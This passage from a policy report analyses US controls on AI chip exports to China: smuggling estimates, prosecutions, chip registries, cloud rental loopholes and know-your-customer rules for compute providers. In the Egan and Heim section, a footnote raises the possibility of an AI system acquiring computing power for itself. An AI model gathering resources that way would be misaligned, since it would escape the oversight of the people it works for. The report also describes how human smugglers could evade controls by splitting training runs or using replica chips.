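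The formula also assumes that the registry lists every chip, that BIS is equally likely to draw any of them, and that a check always exposes a diverted chip. If owners can fool inspectors half the time, the chance that a check finds a diverted chip falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and BIS needs ln(0.1) / ln(0.995) ≈ 459 checks, twice as many. Checks can't find a chip that was never registered. Inspectors also can't save effort by examining 229 chips in one building, because smugglers tend to divert whole orders and the other buildings would remain unchecked.

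The sample is also too small to meet the goal of CNAS's Fist and Grunewald, who wanted to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Detecting 1,000 missing chips among a million would take about 2,300 checks every six months, and detecting 100 would take about 23,000. The program could still warn BIS if enough chips were smuggled to build a large cluster.

### Cost, and the rest of the 2023 plan

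CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million if BIS used some of its existing inspection capacity. A full program would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and only slightly more, $11.8 million, for 5,000, because most of the money would pay for 33 staff. CNAS designed the program to handle up to 30,000 inspections, which would raise the total to about $16.8 million at CNAS's figure of $200 per inspection.

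The paper made three other recommendations:

- The Commerce Department should consider a license or reporting requirement for large chip orders, under which sellers would screen buyers more carefully, for instance by visiting their facilities.
- The United States should encourage countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam to check end users themselves. BIS had carried out only about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide in 2021, for all the goods it controls.
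- Congress should give BIS about $57 million more a year, which would pay for the registry and for $45 million of improvements that CSIS had recommended.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) proposed a cheaper version of the registry, in which anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items abroad within three months would have to report the serial numbers, the new owner and the new location. They thought BIS could do this with its existing budget and legal powers. The threshold would spare small distributors a lot of paperwork, but it would leave small sales out of the database, and these made up much of the smuggling that journalists had found by then.

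### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

The same paper estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That is about 11 times the 2023 model's median for 2024, which was 12,500.

Grunewald and Fist now had evidence from the Chinese market. Reporters had counted about 70 sellers openly advertising controlled chips, and the researchers found 132 listings in their own search of three websites. They multiplied an estimated 38 to 150 sellers by monthly sales of 17 to 1,000 chips each. They also allowed for cloud companies acting as fronts and for the chance that the whole approach was wrong.

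Uncertainty about each seller's monthly sales explains most of why the range is so wide. Seventy sellers would move about 14,000 chips a year at the low end of monthly sales and 840,000 at the high end. Nobody has good data on a typical seller, because reporters are more likely to hear about large orders and the most careful smugglers avoid reporters.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, added a second method in *Diversion and resale* (2026). In it, Isabel Juniewicz estimated smuggling from both ends of the supply chain, adapting the CNAS model of sellers and sales for the Chinese end. For the export end, Juniewicz added up the cases in indictments and news reports, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent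 range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a Blackwell B200 as more than two. The CNAS figure of 140,000 counts chips of any kind, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 660,000, which also covers two years. Epoch AI converted the main estimates into both units, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses:

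| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

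The two chip counts for 2024 are close. The totals through 2025 differ more in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers had moved more Blackwell chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model.

Epoch AI's export-side method is more independent, but it depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Taken at face value, they imply a total of about 375,000 if investigators and journalists find 80 percent of smuggling, and 3 million if they find 10 percent. Epoch AI considered detection rates across that range, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. About nine-tenths of the known total comes from two cases, and no court has decided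 either one.

Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in Epoch AI's largest case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large on a route that prosecutors also describe makes the lowest estimates hard to believe, although customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

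### What prosecutors allege

The larger of the two cases led to an indictment in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, two defendants worked for an American server maker, which Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro, and the third was a broker. They allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and present itself as the final user. The maker shipped the servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, and the company had many of them repackaged and sent to China.

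The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought, and prosecutors do not say that all of it reached China. They allege that the group diverted at least $510 million worth of servers over a few weeks in April and May 2025, but they give no figure for other periods.

In October 2026 prosecutors announced charges against the owner of a California technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and quotes an FBI official's allegation that the buyer was the Chinese government. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.

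In both accounts, a buyer in a third country gets the servers with documents that name a permitted end user, and someone then ships them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth just $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

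Screening by sellers sometimes works. In another Department of Justice case, the defendants allegedly named Thai companies as the end users of servers they tried to buy in 2023 and 2024. Neither sale went through, and in the earlier one a company could not verify the Thai buyer.

But the March indictment shows how inspections can fail. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the server maker's auditors, and later prepared some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counts boxes might accept a replica, but scanning each chip's identity, as CNAS proposes, would expose it. A registry alone would not have helped much, because it would have listed the Southeast Asian company as the owner, as the false documents did.

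### Megaspeed and what an exporter has to know

The other large case in Epoch AI's total is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, with at least 136,000 chips, by November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. They may not be in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

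On December 3, 2026, senators from both parties questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In a written statement, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He said the company was still investigating. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls.

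Under American law, the government can bring criminal charges against an exporter only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it reportedly seldom does. Grunewald and Fist argued that these rules encourage sellers to learn as little as possible about where their chips end up. A registry would change that, because BIS would have its own list and could ask about the missing 50,000 chips directly.

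BIS has had little money for such work. Its 2024 budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million was for export enforcement. The White House asked Congress to raise its total budget to $313 million for fiscal year 2026. A single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three of the deals that journalists had uncovered.

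### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

Critics can argue that the controls have already failed. If the top of Epoch AI's range is right, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips. Sellers told reporters in 2024 that they could deliver chips within weeks, at prices not much above US prices. If the controls had made chips scarce, buyers would probably have bid the price up.

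The median estimate, however, implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. China would then have had about 9 percent of the world's total, compared with about 6 percent without smuggling. By this estimate, smuggling gave Chinese developers much more computing power but left them far behind their American competitors. No one can know how many chips they would have bought without the controls.

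The evidence suggests that smuggling weakens the controls without defeating them if their aim is to limit China's total computing power. The controls look much weaker as a way to keep capable chips from a particular military laboratory. One broker reportedly arranged a single order of 2,400 H100s, more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions, most of them with ties to the government and the defense industry, bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

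### What BIS has adopted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird named all of these countries except Brazil as likely smuggling routes and suggested further study of such a requirement.

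Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

The new requirement lets BIS examine a buyer in Malaysia before the chips leave, instead of relying on the seller. The applications and reports will also give BIS some of the data a registry would hold. But licensing officers, like sellers, can mistake false documents for real ones, and the rule's main provisions don't include random inspections after delivery. Smugglers could also shift to countries outside the five, such as India, where C4ADS found diverted shipments.

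Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, published in April 2026, excludes chips rented in foreign data centers because such rentals were generally legal at the time.

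## Renting chips through the cloud and proposals to identify the customer

Cloud companies rent out AI chips over the internet, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A customer uploads code and data, runs a job on chips in the provider's data center and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. Because the chips stay in the data center, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could still rent thousands of them abroad for most of the time since 2022.

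### Why an export rule did not cover rentals

American export rules apply to goods, software and technology. BIS decided long before the chip controls that selling computing capacity was none of these. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* dates the advisory opinions to 2009, 2011 and 2014. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* explained in May 2023 that BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and regarded the customer, not the provider, as the exporter. A provider that rented H100s to a Chinese firm was therefore not exporting anything. The headquarters clause in the October 2023 rule didn't change this, because it covers only purchases.

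The CSET paper, written with CNAS, found one legal way to control rentals. BIS can forbid "U.S. persons," meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting certain activities even if they export nothing. BIS could arguably have extended this power to cloud services for China, but CSET advised against it because foreign providers could avoid the control by taking Americans off their China sales teams, and no ally had a similar power.

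Providers also had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips those customers used. A control on U.S. persons would punish only those who knew they were serving a prohibited customer, so a provider that did not check its customers would be fairly safe. CSET concluded in this paper that cloud controls would probably fail without a system of customer checks, but it did not propose one.

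### The question BIS asked cloud providers

In the October 2023 rule, BIS asked how an IaaS provider could recognize that a customer was training a large "dual-use" model, one with both civilian and military uses. Providers know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for that use. They normally do not look at the customer's code or data, so they may not know whether a large job will produce a chatbot or a tool for designing weapons.

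CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* again recommended against restricting American providers that serve Chinese companies. It argued that the headquarters clause already addressed the most worrying case, in which a Chinese cloud company fills its own data centers outside China with restricted chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, saw more promise in regulating the cloud, because a government can control rented computing power more flexibly and precisely than exported chips.

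### Two designs for checking customers

The same two researchers had published a full proposal that October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). They borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) rule from banking, where firms must verify who their clients are.

Once a customer's total computing operations passed a threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records. The provider could calculate that total from the chip-hours on its bills. It would report a customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer matched one of the government's "high-risk" profiles. Commerce could also make providers refuse large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

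Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. They left open whether technology companies that train models on their own chips should keep similar records. In a footnote, they said another reason to verify identities was to make sure the customer was a legal entity and not an AI system acquiring computing power for itself.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers in enforcing AI regulation generally. Providers would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. The checks would depend on the regulation. If a law applied to training runs above a certain size, for example, the provider would check whether a job was a training run and how much computing power it had used, and report this to the regulator.

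Providers could do much of this without reading a customer's files. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and constantly exchanging data for weeks, whereas the load from running a model for the public rises and falls with demand. These patterns can distinguish large-scale training from other work, but they reveal little about what the model is for, so they would only partly answer BIS's question.

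### The executive order and the 2024 proposed rule

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model would count if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a sufficiently powerful cluster in one data center.

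Commerce proposed the regulations in January 2024. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), which introduces an analysis by Tim Fist of CNAS, notes that they also carried out an order President Trump had signed in 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, connected the proposal to the chip controls in an interview quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*, pointing out that American data centers held the chips the government was trying to keep from China.

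The proposal would require an identity check whenever a customer opened an account, however little computing power the customer wanted. Providers would collect details such as names, addresses, payment methods and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who owned them. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks, the provider would have to report it to Commerce within 15 days of learning of it.

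Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce could still have finished the identity rules, but it had not done so by June 2026. That month, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at CNAS, pointed out that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

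### How large a job reaches 10^26 operations

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Training software might achieve 40 percent of that, or roughly 4 × 10^14, because chips spend time waiting for data. The order's threshold then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A customer with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the order's computing threshold, and one with 30,000 would need 96. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 percent of that amount of computation, so the threshold would not have covered it.

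The requirement for a powerful cluster left another gap. The order set the minimum at a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their fastest dense speed. A customer could rent 30,000 H100s for just over three months, perform more than 10^26 operations and still fall outside the order's temporary definition.

Splitting a training run among providers would hide it even if each provider counted operations correctly. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s from three providers in turn, for 32 days each. When one rental ends, the customer copies the partly trained model to the next provider and continues training. Each provider counts about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the threshold, so none has anything to report. The customer doesn't need the newer methods for training across distant sites, because it uses only one site at a time.

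Egan and Heim recognized the danger of evasion and wanted providers to work with each other and with the government. They also asked for guidance on how providers, which are competitors, could share information without breaking antitrust law. Alternatively, every provider could report jobs above 10^25 operations to Commerce, which could add them up. That would catch all three pieces in the example but also cover many more ordinary customers. If the customer rented through three shell companies, Commerce could add up the pieces only after someone had traced the companies to the same owner.

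### Is rental a loophole or a point of control?

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the basic case for restricting rentals is that it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. A model trained on rented chips is just as useful to an army as one trained on chips the developer owns.

Others think the government should prefer renting chips to selling them because renting lets it keep some control. Egan and Heim argued along these lines in 2023, and CNAS later published an article titled *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. Once a chip is in China, the United States cannot take it back or see how it is used, and its owner can combine it with others into a larger cluster. A cloud customer has computing power only for as long as the provider supplies it. The provider can also see how much each customer uses, so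 a government could restrict the largest users and leave small ones alone.

This argument is convincing as a comparison between renting and selling, but it is a much weaker defense of the rentals that actually took place, because no one was required to monitor them. A provider can cut off a customer only if it or the government knows there is a reason to, and many of the data centers in question belong to foreign companies. Cutting off access also does not undo a finished training run, since the customer may already have downloaded the model and can then run it on other chips.

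In December 2023, Fist said that some people wanted to ban exports of all AI technology to China, including cloud access, while others, like CNAS, favored "surgical" limits with thresholds. He predicted that under either approach "controls are getting expanded and companies won't like it" (Inside AI Policy, 2023). By 2026, the CNAS fellow writing in Issues in Science and Technology was warning about every day that the United States failed "to close the door" to Chinese use of American computing power.

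### Privacy, cost and foreign competitors

Lawfare warned that the Biden-era rules could raise concerns abroad about privacy, dependence on large American companies and the reach of American law. Egan and Heim answered that their scheme did not sacrifice privacy because providers already had the usage figures. That is a good reply for data on chip-hours, but it does not cover the names, payment details and internet addresses that the 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect, even from customers who wanted only a small server.

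The cost of identifying customers depends on the threshold in the same way. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, a job of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Few customers spend that much, and a provider would want to know who they were anyway. Checking every new account is a far larger task. Banks do this, but people can open a cloud account in minutes, and many providers compete on that convenience.

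Egan and Heim expected that under a blanket ban on Chinese customers, American cloud companies would lose market share and China would put all its effort into its own chips or find computing power elsewhere. A rule that applies only to American providers has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a customer who dislikes the checks can go to a provider in another country.

Foreign cloud providers still need chips, and the best ones are American. The United States could require foreign data centers to check their customers as a condition of buying Nvidia's chips, instead of trying to regulate their services directly. This works as long as the data centers have no good alternative supplier.

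### Reported rentals by Chinese companies

Chinese companies have rented chips this way on a large scale. *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data center contractor Introl, describes how INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia.

IAPS calculated that if Chinese companies were renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, as reports suggested, rentals would increase China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent. The 670,000 figure is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The percentage is less certain because it depends on how much computing power China already has. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China has a total of around two million H100-equivalents, in which case the rentals would add about a third.

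In May 2025, BIS warned that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies and that those models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial rentals.

### The November 2026 license requirement

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the exporter knows they are for a data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. It avoided the limits of its old position on services by regulating the chip according to who will use it, so the rule can apply to a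 foreign provider that employs no Americans.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can offer these customers up to 757 H100s without a license. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on that many chips, but a run the size of DeepSeek V3's would take about five months. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would have a combined TPP at least six times the threshold.

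According to Morrison Foerster, an operator must count data centers together if it has linked them to share work as one system. This makes it harder to split a training run among neighboring sites. But a company that only wants to run a finished model can divide the work among unconnected data centers, each below the limit, because the copies of the model don't need to communicate.

The rule also requires data centers and chip sellers to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them, which in effect creates a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for part of the cloud market. The Megaspeed case illustrates the risk that a provider that checks only the name on a contract will miss a Chinese parent or customer behind it.

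The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products in an online shop, again raises the question BIS asked in 2023 about how a cloud provider can tell what a customer is doing with rented chips. ByteDance, for example, runs recommendation feeds and also develops language models. A data center operator that rents chips to such a company has to know which of the two they are used for, and may not be able to tell from usage figures alone.

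Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." An operator that already has its chips mainly risks losing access to the next generation. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may dispute past deals as well as future ones.

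The politics of the rule are also unsettled. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

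### What Congress could add

The new restrictions apply to overseas data centers. A Chinese company might therefore rent chips from a data center in the United States, where the provider can buy them without an export license. The Carnegie Endowment had warned of this shift in May 2026 and recommended closing both routes at once.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS would no longer have to attach its conditions to a shipment of chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill.

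Crowell & Moring also warned that the bill could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies had built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that they were not exporting anything. The extent of the disruption would depend on the regulations BIS writes. A limit on clusters of thousands of chips would affect few customers, but the bill's definition of remote access is broad. According to IAPS, the House version appears to cover software as a service, in which customers use a finished program online. If so, BIS might be able to restrict who uses an American AI model as well as who rents the chips to train one. IAPS advised Congress to spell out what BIS could control, but did not want it to exclude such services.

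The AI Overwatch Act deals with remote access more narrowly, by requiring certification for chip exports and covering overseas data centers. The reported deal on the defense bill includes three chip measures, among them the AI Overwatch Act but not the Remote Access Security Act.
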